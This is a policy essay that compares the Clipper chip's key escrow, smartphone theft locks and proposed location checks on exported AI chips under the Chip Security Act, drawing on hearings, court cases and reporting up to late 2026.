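### How the police could decrypt a call

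At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a new 80-bit session key. The chips used this key with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher, to encrypt the conversation. An 80-bit key has 24 more bits than a DES key, so there are 2^24 (about 16.8 million) times as many keys to try.

Each chip also had to send a Law Enforcement Access Field, which had three parts:

| Part | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
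| Serial number | 32 bits | Identifies the chip |
| Encrypted session key | 80 bits | Lets someone with the chip's own key, the "unit key", recover the session key |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip reject a false field |

The chip encrypted all 128 bits with a "family key", which was the same in every Clipper chip. The police had the family key too, so they could read the serial number. With a wiretap order, they would then proceed as follows:

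1. They sent the serial number and proof of their legal authority to two escrow agents, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury.
2. Each agent returned its part of the unit key.
3. The police combined the parts and used the unit key to decrypt the session key.
4. They decrypted the conversation. Both phones used the same session key, so one unit key was enough for both sides of the call.

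Each of the key's two parts was 80 bits long, the same length as the key, though people called them halves. To combine them, the police compared the parts bit by bit and wrote 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. If one part began 1011 and the other 0110, the key began 1101. An agent with only one part learned nothing about the key, because each bit of the other part was equally likely to be 0 or 1.

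This protected users against one dishonest agent, but not against a dishonest factory, where the whole key existed while the chip was being programmed. It also didn't limit what the police could do with a key. A chip kept the same unit key for life, so anyone who kept a copy could decrypt its later calls and any earlier ones they had recorded. Officials planned equipment that would delete the key when the wiretap order expired, but the system in use in early 1996 still couldn't do this, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a committee of outside experts.

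### Pressure without a mandate

In February 1994 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the design a federal standard. The official notice, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), describes use of the standard as "totally voluntary", even for federal agencies. In practice, the standard let agencies order Clipper equipment without first obtaining a waiver from the DES standard. The government could not have forced private companies to use the chip without new legislation, but officials told the National Research Council they hoped it would become the standard in practice. If Clipper phones became popular enough, competing phones without escrow might disappear from the shops.

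Export rules added to the pressure. American firms could sell strong encryption at home, but they needed a State Department licence to export it because the law classed it as a munition. A firm that wanted to sell one product worldwide had a good reason to leave strong encryption out. Clipper was supposed to be an exception. Blaze recalls that products with the chip could be freely exported, but under the 1994 notice exporters still needed a licence, and the only customers it mentions are American companies and individuals operating abroad. The administration was still considering broader exports.

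The government also controlled the supply of chips, because a single company, Mykotronx, programmed all of them. This followed from the decision to keep the Skipjack cipher secret. NIST argued that if the cipher were public, anyone could build a device that used it without the escrow feature. Programmers can take software apart, which makes it hard to keep a cipher secret there, so the government required tamper-resistant chips from a company with secure premises and cleared staff. NIST was willing to approve other suppliers that met the same conditions. But the secrecy also prevented customers from checking what they were buying and software companies from adding the cipher to their programs.

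### Who bought the phones

By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 phones across four models in the range, according to the National Research Council. Two of the models had no Clipper chip and used AT&T's own ciphers. The model that had only Clipper went mainly to US government customers. If the government bought all 9,000 devices in the FBI's plan, it accounted for at least 60 percent of these sales.

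Even the government made little use of AT&T's Clipper devices. In a note accompanying the Flickr photograph *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, Blaze writes that most of the units the government bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. He also describes AT&T as the only company that built a commercial product around the chip. Another company, Cycomm, had agreed to work with AT&T to develop Clipper attachments for Motorola mobile phones, and expected to have them ready in 1996.

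The escrow system was very expensive for so few users. NIST had estimated that it would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Divided among 15,000 phones, the running cost would be more than $1,000 per phone per year, about as much as the phone itself. The true cost per device would be lower, because the same agents also held keys for Fortezza, a related computer card.

Fortezza sold better because the government needed it for its own work. The NSA sought bids for 750,000 of the cards to protect a Defense Department messaging network. Government purchasing could therefore create a large internal market for escrowed equipment, but it did not lead private customers to buy it.

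### The 16-bit checksum

In 1994 Blaze found a way to use Skipjack while defeating the escrow. The NSA had lent him an early version of the Fortezza card, then called Tessera, whose chip had all of Clipper's functions. He wanted to know how a receiving chip could verify that an access field was genuine.

The receiving chip could not check the encrypted session key, because it did not have the other chip's unit key. It relied on the checksum, which depended on the session key and other data that both chips had. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could have a chip test false fields until it accepted one, then send that field with the call. The other phone would work normally, and the conversation would still have the full protection of Skipjack. Police who decrypted the false field would find a meaningless serial number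 and no usable session key.

A longer checksum would have made this much harder. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the search would have taken 65,536 times as long. However, the three parts already filled the 128-bit field, so the designers would have had to enlarge the field or shorten another part.

NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met the government's "basic design objective" of giving users secure communications that the police could lawfully tap. According to a 1994 article in EFF's archive, an AT&T spokesman said the attack did not apply to the company's phone because the phone's owner had no access to the field. That was a reasonable defence of the phone as AT&T sold it, but someone who built their own device around the chip would have had that access.

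According to the National Research Council, an escrow feature only has to be harder to bypass than unescrowed encryption is to build or obtain, because people who want to avoid the police will choose the easier option. By that standard the flaw did little practical harm, since criminals could already use other encryption. But it considerably damaged Clipper's reputation, because the New York Times reported it at the top of its front page. Sessions had warned that the procedures must be flawless and also "create a strong perception" of being so.

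### Why Clipper failed

Blaze doesn't think his discovery was the main reason Clipper failed. He told Gizmodo that the flaw could have been fixed and that Clipper was "killed for the wrong reasons". The timing supports this, because the public had rejected the plan before he found the flaw. Before approving the standard, NIST received 298 comments from companies and individuals, and nearly all opposed it. EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of them, so the total partly reflects an organised campaign, but industry groups objected as well, and 15 of the 22 that commented were concerned about the secret cipher.

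Outside experts with security clearances had examined Skipjack and found no shortcut for breaking it, though they had limited time. The NSA published the cipher in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. Publishing it earlier would have removed the protection that NIST considered essential to escrow. Critics also objected that the government held the keys and that thieves would want to steal them, and even a perfect cipher would not have solved either problem.

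Many people also feared that a voluntary chip would prepare the way for a ban on other encryption. The administration said it had no such plan, but the National Research Council pointed out that no administration can bind its successors, and that widespread use of escrow would make a later ban easier. NIST approved the standard despite this opposition, though the opposition may have discouraged the government from seeking a law to make escrow compulsory.

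Weak sales of the AT&T phone are only weak evidence that buyers rejected escrow. Sessions reported that the device would cost the government about $1,000 with either DES or Clipper, so escrow did not make it noticeably more expensive, and few people may have wanted to pay that much for any encrypted telephone. Stronger evidence is that AT&T went on to offer models with its own ciphers, and that the Clipper-only model sold mainly to the government.

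Clipper probably failed mainly because customers had alternatives. A Clipper chip cost about $10 in bulk, which hardly mattered in a $1,000 phone. But programmers could increasingly add encryption to a product at almost no cost per copy, while many computers would have needed new hardware to use an escrow chip or card. Customers who distrusted the government could easily avoid Clipper by using software instead. Foreign products probably mattered less at first. The National Research Council found in 1996 that American companies still generally offered integrated products with encryption, although it doubted that this would last.

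By then the administration had turned to software. In 1995 it proposed to relax export controls on programs with keys of up to 64 bits if a certified agent held the keys. That attempt and later ones also failed, and by the end of the decade the government had relaxed the export rules for mass-market products without requiring escrow.

The police seem to have managed without Clipper for some time. Blaze cites the official report on wiretaps in 2010, which found encryption in only six of 3,194 cases and found that it never prevented the police from obtaining the evidence. Those figures understate the problem if investigators didn't request wiretaps on services they knew they couldn't decrypt. They also date from before encrypted messaging apps became common.

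### Clipper in the debate over AI chips

In 2025, a Chinese regulator alleged that Nvidia's H20 chip could be tracked and disabled remotely. Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, then denied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips have such features, and used Clipper as a warning against adding them. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* suggests that his real audience was American lawmakers, who were considering the Chip Security Act.

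Reber is right that Clipper undermined users' confidence and that its list of keys would have been a valuable target. He also writes that its flaws could have let "malicious parties" tamper with the software, but the flaw that Blaze found let users escape surveillance and did not help anyone spy on them. The government could decrypt a conversation with the right key, but it couldn't turn off the phone because Clipper had no kill switch.

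CNAS, by contrast, presents Clipper as a bad design and compares it with a good one, Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that helps ensure an iPhone runs only legitimate system software. In its view, a control on AI chips can resemble either, depending on the design. The comparison with Apple is a little too favourable, because the Secure Enclave mainly protects a phone's owner, whereas a location check on an exported chip would serve a government that suspects the owner of smuggling.

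The analogy with Clipper is weakest for a feature that only reports location, because such a feature has no equivalent of the unit key and gives nobody access to the owner's data. An honest buyer would therefore give up much less than a Clipper user did.

The comparison with Clipper is somewhat stronger for offline licensing, under which a chip slows down or stops when its licence runs out. The licence issuer gets no access to data, but the chip's owner depends on the issuer as Clipper's users depended on the escrow agents. Working chips could stop if the issuer lost its signing key or refused a renewal, and smuggled chips could keep running if a thief copied the key.

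Unlike Clipper, which customers could replace with cheap software, an advanced AI chip has no downloadable substitute. A government could therefore impose a control on AI chips more easily, but smugglers would have much more reason to break it. NIST estimated that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to reverse-engineer Clipper. The National Research Council collected other estimates, which ranged from a project for bright graduate students to $50 million. At $40,000 each, the 2,400 chips smuggled through Malaysia would be worth $96 million, enough to pay for many attacks at the cost NIST estimated, if one success unlocked the whole shipment.

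The analogy with AI chips is strongest on distrust. Chinese officials accused Nvidia, without publishing any evidence, of hiding a control, and a real, compulsory control would make such suspicions harder to dismiss. But a location check could avoid one of Clipper's main problems because it doesn't need a secret cipher. Its designers could publish the whole method and keep only the keys secret. Before the chips went on sale, outside researchers could then look for mistakes such as a checksum that is too short, though buyers would still have to trust that the chips matched the published design.

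## Theft locks on smartphones

Smartphone owners benefit from a theft lock because it makes a stolen phone useless to anyone else, whereas Clipper's buyers gained nothing from the escrow feature. Minnesota and California passed laws in 2014 that required such protection on new phones from July 2015. Apple had already introduced its own lock in 2013.

### How an activation lock works

An activation lock ties a phone to its owner's account with the company behind its operating system. According to Apple's *Activation Lock security*, an iPhone requests an activation certificate from an Apple server during setup. If the lock is on, the user must enter the account credentials of the person who turned it on, and setup stops without a valid certificate. Erasing the phone therefore doesn't help a thief. Google's equivalent for Android, factory reset protection, also requires the previous owner's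 credentials after a reset.

An older defence, the network blocklist, uses the IMEI, a number that identifies the phone's modem. When a customer reports a theft, the network adds the number to a list maintained by the GSMA, an association of mobile operators, and participating networks refuse to connect the phone. Darren Scates, the technology chief of London's Metropolitan Police, told MPs in June 2025 that the list covered only about 10 percent of the world's operators. Coverage was poor in most of Africa, the Middle East and the Far East, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). A thief can get around a blocklist by exporting the phone, but an activation lock works in every country because the phone has to contact the same company's server.

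### How the lock became standard

Gary Davis, a senior director at Apple, told the MPs that the company introduced Activation Lock in response to public concern about theft. American prosecutors were also pressing for such locks. San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, sponsored the California bill, according to iClarified's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring All Smartphones Sold in California* (2014). The wireless industry's trade association, CTIA, was preparing a voluntary programme to start in July 2015, the technology site Phone Scoop reported, but both states still passed laws.

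Minnesota passed the first state kill-switch law in May 2014. The Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota passes first-in-nation smart phone 'kill switch' law* described it as requiring a kill switch on every new phone, but the law requires much less. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2025* (2025), a phone must either come with free "antitheft functionality" or be able to download it, so a manufacturer could comply without installing anything. MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) reported a critic's view that the law was toothless.

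The California Legislature argued in *SB 962* (2014) that locks must be ubiquitous to deter theft, because thieves can't tell which phones have them. Suppose a thief can sell an unlocked phone for £350 and a locked one for £50 as parts. If a fifth of phones have locks, a phone snatched at random is worth £290 on average, so theft still pays well. If nine-tenths have them, the average falls to £80. Each owner who turns on the lock therefore protects other owners too, which is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to individuals.

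California's law, reproduced in Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017), requires smartphones to have a lock that can disable calls, texts, browsing and apps for an unauthorised user and still works after a factory reset. The phone must prompt its owner to turn on the lock during setup, but the owner may decline or turn it off later. The lock need not block emergency calls. The law excludes tablets, laptops, basic phones and second-hand sales.

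The maker or the operating-system company has to provide the lock, but shops face the penalty. Anyone who knowingly sells a non-compliant phone may have to pay $500 to $2,500 per phone, so a chain that sold 10,000 could owe $5 million to $25 million. Successful hacking counts as a violation only if the shop already knew that nobody could fix the flaw. The law is therefore better suited to ensuring that phones have a lock than that the lock keeps thieves out.

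California also restricted government use of the lock, presumably because officials could otherwise use it to disable phones during a protest. Any official request to interrupt service through the lock must comply with a section of the state's Public Utilities Code.

Two companies could provide locks for nearly the whole market. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the MPs' hearing, put Google's share of the world's phones at 52 percent and Apple's at 48 percent. Davis thought Apple's share was lower, but he didn't name another large supplier. Apple controls the iPhone's hardware and software, so it can update its phones directly, but Google depends on Samsung and other manufacturers to adapt each version of Android. Simon Wingrove, a Google engineer, told the MPs that security improvements can take some time to reach users.

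### What happened to theft

There is little evidence on the first years. In London, iPhone thefts fell 24 percent within months of Apple's 2013 lock, while thefts of Samsung phones rose 3 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide*. The figures come from a report by Secure Our Smartphones, an American initiative that campaigned for locks. Better policing would probably have reduced thefts of both brands, so the contrast suggests that the lock had an effect. But the figures cover only a few months, and changes in how many people carried each brand could also have affected them.

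Dion Price, who runs the phone-locking company Trustonic, told the MPs that California's law had initially cut theft by about half. He said the effect then faded because no central body managed the locks. He cited no data, and his company sells that kind of management. There seems to be no controlled study that could settle the question, and one would be difficult to do because Apple didn't limit its lock to one state, leaving no obvious comparison group.

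London's recent figures are more detailed. The 2023 total is the sum of the thefts and robberies reported in The Independent's *Stop releasing phone thieves who reoffend, Met police chief urges courts*. The other figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026).

| Period | Phone thefts and robberies in London |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 67,146 |
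| 2024 | 81,439 |
| 2025 | 71,867 |
| January to August 2025 | 49,136 |
| January to August 2026 | 39,793 |

Offences rose by about a fifth in 2024, more than ten years after Apple introduced the lock. They have since fallen, but the Met's headline "four-year low" is only the lowest August total since 2022. London recorded 3,963 offences in August 2026, still about 20 percent more than in August 2022.

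Apple strengthened its protection worldwide in 2026, but that can't explain the fall in 2025. The police had also begun using drones, fast electric bikes and live facial recognition, and in September 2026 they arrested more than 700 people. Where thefts fell also suggests that policing was responsible. London recorded 6,700 fewer thefts and robberies in the first five months of 2026, and Westminster accounted for about 4,500 of that drop, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*. The police had concentrated on Westminster, whereas Apple's change applied to iPhones everywhere.

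### Why stolen iPhones kept working

Davis told the MPs that 91 percent of Apple's UK users had Activation Lock turned on. Yet iPhones made up about 80 percent of the phones that Londoners reported stolen. Stolen phones sold for £300 to £400 on the street, compared with £1,000 or more new.

The police gave Apple and Google the IMEIs of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked where they had reconnected. About three-quarters had gone abroad, with some 28 percent in Algeria and another 28 percent in China or Hong Kong. Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Met, later said that around 80 percent of phones stolen in London were reactivated elsewhere, according to LBC's *'You need to give up'*.

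If the lock had always worked and thieves had stolen iPhones at random, only about 9 percent of the stolen phones could have been reactivated. Some of the reconnections may have been locked phones contacting Apple during a failed setup. But Rowley blamed security flaws for most reactivations, so the lock probably failed on a large scale.

Thieves could also get past the lock by learning the owner's passcode. Katarina Zotovic, an analyst at the consultancy S-RM, described thieves who watch people enter their codes in bars and then take the phones, gaining full control of them. To prevent this, Apple introduced a feature in 2024 called Stolen Device Protection, which makes a phone harder to unlock or change when it is away from familiar places such as home or work. About 55 percent of users had turned it on by June 2025.

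Davis gave the MPs an example of why Apple had not turned the feature on for everybody. His wife had dropped her iPhone and damaged the camera that recognises her face, and she had to go home before she could unlock it. Google had similar concerns about locking phones that go offline suspiciously, because this could annoy people in rural areas with poor reception.

In 2026 Apple made stronger protection the default, and Rowley said that reactivations had fallen to 20 percent or less. A drop from 80 percent to 20 is a fall of three-quarters, not the fall of around 60 percent given in press reports. The size of the fall is uncertain, because the Met said in its announcement only that "a significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated, and didn't give the sample's size. Recently stolen phones have also had less time to reach a buyer or someone who can unlock them.

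### The dispute over blocking stolen phones

In October 2023 the Metropolitan Police asked Apple and Google to refuse cloud services to any phone whose IMEI had been reported stolen. Such a block would protect owners who hadn't turned on the activation lock, and it would work in countries whose networks ignore the blocklist. Neither company had agreed by the time the MPs held their hearing 20 months later.

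Apple worried that people would report other people's phones as stolen. Davis said that more than 1,000 people a month already tried to impersonate Apple's customers, some of them to obtain data for blackmail. The police had raised the concern about false reports with Vodafone, which blocks stolen phones on its own network. Vodafone reported no significant abuse and could unblock a phone blocked by mistake. Its experience is useful evidence, although a worldwide block on cloud services might attract more abuse than a block on British networks. Wingrove said that Google could already block a phone through its owner's account. He added that the networks owned the IMEI database, so using it for another purpose would require agreement across the industry.

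The MPs suspected a commercial motive. Replacing London's stolen phones cost owners and insurers about £50 million a year, and phones reactivated abroad could bring in more revenue from apps and services. Davis rejected the accusation, and Wingrove said that theft protection helps to sell phones. But when Onwurah asked for evidence that customers switched brands because of security, neither could provide any. The companies therefore had mixed incentives, but that doesn't prove that they delayed deliberately.

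The committee complained to the Home Secretary in a letter reported in the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*. In March 2026 Rowley told the companies he would call for legislation unless they acted. In June the Met and Apple announced that they had begun sharing the identifiers of stolen phones to see whether the phones reappeared. Samsung and Google were also making changes. The central banks had obtained tracking dots through a similar mix of cooperation and possible regulation, but Rowley made his threat in public.

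The Met still wants a law, and has asked the Home Office to prepare minimum technical standards that would make stolen phones unusable and to require companies to publish how many are reconnected. Publishing these figures would help even without a technical standard, because outsiders can see that a phone has a lock but need the companies' records to see how often it fails.

### How thieves adapted

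Thieves wrap phones in foil to block the signals that owners use to track or lock them. The Met says early data indicate that, as phones have become more secure, criminals increasingly contact victims on their other devices and pose as trusted organisations to get their passwords. Some threaten victims who refuse.

Gangs can also sell a locked phone for parts. Price estimated that 7 to 9 percent of stolen phones worldwide were sold this way, and said the screen of an expensive iPhone could be worth several hundred dollars. Apple responded by linking parts to the owner's account. As Zotovic understood it, though, a stolen part still works in another phone with reduced functions, so it keeps some of its value. Rowley expects more gangs to turn to parts and to earn less from them.

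Stolen phones are still exported in large numbers. One smuggling network sent up to 40,000 from the UK to China between 2024 and 2025. According to LBC's *Force tech giants to make stolen phones 'unusable bricks'*, phones from London sell for more in China because they lack restrictions that the Chinese authorities impose. But an exporter who can't get past the activation lock can sell only the phone's parts.

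Zotovic also questioned the assumption that a lower resale value always reduces theft. Organised gangs might steal more phones to maintain their income, so a lock that removed half the value might reduce theft less than hoped, and she thought locks might need to remove the value completely. London's figures can't be used to test this idea, because the police and Apple both increased their efforts in 2026.

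### Who wants the lock to work

Some people cite phone locks as a model for controls on AI chips. Nvidia's Reber rejects the comparison because phone features such as remote wiping are optional software that the user controls. He argues that a kill switch built into a chip would be a flaw that its owner couldn't remove.

He is right that the phone laws let owners refuse the lock, and a government that wanted to stop smuggling could hardly give chip buyers the same choice. But he overstates how much control users have over phone locks in general. Apple offers a version of Activation Lock that employers and schools can turn on and off from a server for devices they own but other people carry.

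Lenders go further and have phones disabled if buyers stop paying for them, a service Trustonic provides using the manufacturers' locking tools. Price said that one Mexican customer had been losing 35 percent of the phones it financed to missed payments, fraud and theft, and that Trustonic reduced this to less than 1 percent in 18 months. Those figures are a vendor's claim about its own product, but the service shows that companies already sell locks meant to work against the person holding the phone, who may have bought it lawfully.

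A stronger reason to doubt the comparison is that a phone's owner helps the ordinary theft lock work. The owner turns it on, keeps the password secret, installs updates and reports the theft. The thief has the phone but not the password, so must trick the owner or find a flaw in the lock. A chip smuggler is often the buyer, or works with the buyer. The smuggler then has any password the buyer has, and the data centre will not report the chips missing.

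The exporter or the government would therefore have to control a chip lock, as a lender controls the lock on a financed phone. This would raise Reber's concern about outside control and Apple's concern about false reports, since an impostor who could get chips blocked might shut down an honest customer's data centre. A chip lock may also be easier to evade than a lender's phone lock. Trustonic can lock a phone only when the phone has a signal, and most borrowers want their phones connected, but a smuggler may be able to run chips offline.

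## Location checks on AI chips

The Chip Security Act, the leading American proposal for AI chips, would help officials discover that an exported chip was no longer where it should be. Unlike a phone locked by a lender, the chip would keep working. The Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

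### How the Act reached the defence bill

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates from 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced a matching bill in the House a week later, with co-sponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The bill met little opposition in the committee. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the result as 42–0.

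The Act met more opposition from technology companies. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website, reported that the Act would go into the Senate's defence bill despite significant industry opposition. By November the Senate's version of the bill included the Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

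On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the Act needed. People familiar with the negotiations told Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland that the bill had changed very little and the final package might appear within days. Both chambers still had to pass it.

### What exporters would have to do

The House bill of May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export (AGORA, *Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025). Later versions allowed more time and more choice. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages of the committee's version. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the House defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

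| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a basic control | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the control must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Reports to the Commerce Department | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | A rule must require a report whenever the control fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | A rule may require such a report |
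| First study of stronger controls | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger controls that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The change to reporting matters more than the extra six months. Under the 2025 bill, an exporter had to report a diversion only if it obtained credible information about one, so an exporter that asked no questions would have had little to report. The committee's version required exporters to report a missing confirmation even without evidence of diversion, once they had had reasonable time to fix a technical fault, so the government would have learned of chips that stopped responding. Under the June amendment, the Commerce Department's rule "may include" the reporting duty, which leaves the decision to the department.

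Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, considers the deadlines far too slow. If the president signed the June text at the end of December 2026, exporters might not need a basic control until the end of 2027, or a stronger one until the end of 2030, though the department could act sooner. One year is plausible for a basic control because makers could add a location check through firmware, and the June text rules out using the Act to order checks that need physical changes to hardware.

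The Act would cover chips and computers in certain classes on the US export-control list, such as 3A090. The June text limits this to products designed or marketed for data centres, so it would not cover gaming cards. It also excludes ordinary central processors, most network switches and any chips inside the United States. It would bind chip designers such as Nvidia, but not foundries that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC.

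The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects the committee's version to require only ten more employees and $12 million at the Commerce Department up to 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). CBO does not count the control itself as a mandate on licensed exporters, because nobody is entitled to an export licence and the government can attach conditions to one. The government is in a strong position because a designer that refuses the condition loses the sale.

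Huizenga's text also addresses competition from foreign chips without such controls. The Commerce Department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if the department's other export powers had not dealt with the foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. These conditions would make it hard for the department to grant a waiver merely because Nvidia complained of losing customers.

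### Audits, declarations and pings

An exporter might comply without changing any chip. Huizenga's amendment lists several acceptable mechanisms:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- Periodic declarations by an American company, or another that the Commerce Department trusts, that it can account for all its chips and keeps secure control of them.
- Timed messages, or "pings", between the chip and a trusted server.
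- Any other mechanism that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The "attestations" in the amendment are declarations made by a company, not by a device. The department could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a declaration from an American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia but require pings from an unknown local reseller.

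Audits are the easiest control to understand, but smugglers can prepare for them. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare the site before the auditors arrived. The smuggler in the CNAS account did this with his 2,400 chips in Malaysia. Defendants in another case allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Dummy servers can fool an inspector who only counts boxes, but they would fail a check that required each chip to sign a message with its private key.

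Pings may also cost less than sending inspectors. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that they were the cheapest option. Infobae reports this finding in *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The magazine considered pings the hardest option to evade.

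### How a timed reply limits the distance

Like HDCP's timing check, a ping uses the reply time to limit how far away a device can be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which servers at known places, called landmarks, exchange signed messages with a chip. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explained to Transformer that modern AI chips can already prove their identity cryptographically. A check could work as follows:

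1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
4. The server multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of the signal to get the greatest possible distance.

In symbols, if the signal travels at speed *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the distance *d* can't be more than *vt*/2.

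Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and uses a landmark server in nearby Singapore. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the signed reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre.

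A conservative calculation would use the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, in case a smuggler used a radio link for part of the route. The limit would then be 600 kilometres, which still excludes China.

The method can usually identify a chip's country but not its building. Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, also expects country-level accuracy. Identifying the country is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so if a chip took 4 milliseconds to reply to a server there, it could still be in much of the neighbouring Chinese region. To rule out China, the reply would have to arrive within about 1 millisecond, which many ordinary connections can't manage. Using several landmarks would help, because the chip must be within the maximum distance set by each one's reply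 time.

### Delays, relays, stolen keys and silence

A delay makes the result less informative but not wrong. If the reply from Johor takes 30 milliseconds because the network is busy, the result shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres, which includes Hong Kong. An honest owner may look suspicious, but a smuggler can't exploit delay to make a distant chip look close. The server can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby.

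The time the chip takes to sign its answer also raises the distance limit. Signing that takes 20 milliseconds adds 2,000 kilometres, however good the network is. The server could subtract an expected signing time to tighten the limit, but a chip that signed faster than expected could then be farther away than the limit. Designers may do better to shorten the timed step, as HDCP does by having the devices agree on a secret beforehand.

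A smuggler might instead leave an ordinary computer in Johor to relay the server's messages to a chip in Hong Kong. The relay doesn't save any time, because the random number still has to reach the chip and the signature has to return. With a limit of 4 milliseconds, the relay fails. But if the server allows 30 milliseconds so that honest customers with slow connections pass, a chip in Hong Kong could pass even without a relay. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to choose between more false alarms and more undetected smuggling.

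Stolen keys are more dangerous because they can make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. If a smuggler extracts a chip's private key and copies it to a computer in Johor, Malaysia, that computer can reply with a valid signature in 4 milliseconds. The server then records the chip as being in Malaysia while the chip runs in China. Even if every chip has its own key, extracting each one might be worthwhile when chips cost $40,000 each.

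The simplest evasion is to disconnect the chip. The server then gets no response, so officials can tell that something is wrong but not where the chip has gone. The chip keeps computing because the check only reports. Missing responses could still help investigators, who have "no idea which chips to target", according to Fist in TechSpot. If 2,400 chips stopped responding in the same month, officials would know which buyer to visit, and Nvidia could refuse that buyer's next order. The smuggler could start again with a new shell company within days, so a check would limit smuggling only if officials acted on the missing responses before the next shipment.

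A location check also misses customers who use chips over the internet. A Chinese company can rent computing power in a Malaysian data centre, and every ping will correctly place the chip in Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued separate rules on such rentals in November 2026, according to *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (Moran, 2026).

### The evidence of smuggling

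In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Transformer cites several reports that contradict him. The New York Times reported that vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling H100s. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips on their way to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The Financial Times found that over three months, $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China through ports in Southeast Asia.

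American prosecutors have since brought several cases. A November 2025 indictment concerned chips allegedly smuggled through Thailand and Malaysia, according to a House committee on China, whose press release is the basis of Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In March 2026 prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. The Washington Examiner describes another case that month, in which three people allegedly planned to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 per chip, close to the price of a server with eight of them, so the 600 were probably servers.

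These are accusations, and they cover only schemes that somebody noticed, so they can't show how much smuggling there is. Grunewald told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. At $40,000 per chip, the Financial Times figure would mean about 25,000 chips, only 2 or 3 percent of what Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025. That many could still equip a large data centre for one Chinese developer.

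By October 2026 Nvidia no longer denied that diversion happened. According to Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review that the amount the authorities and the press had found was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. That comparison counts only the chips that were found, and investigators have no reliable way of finding missing ones.

### How Nvidia came to require tracking

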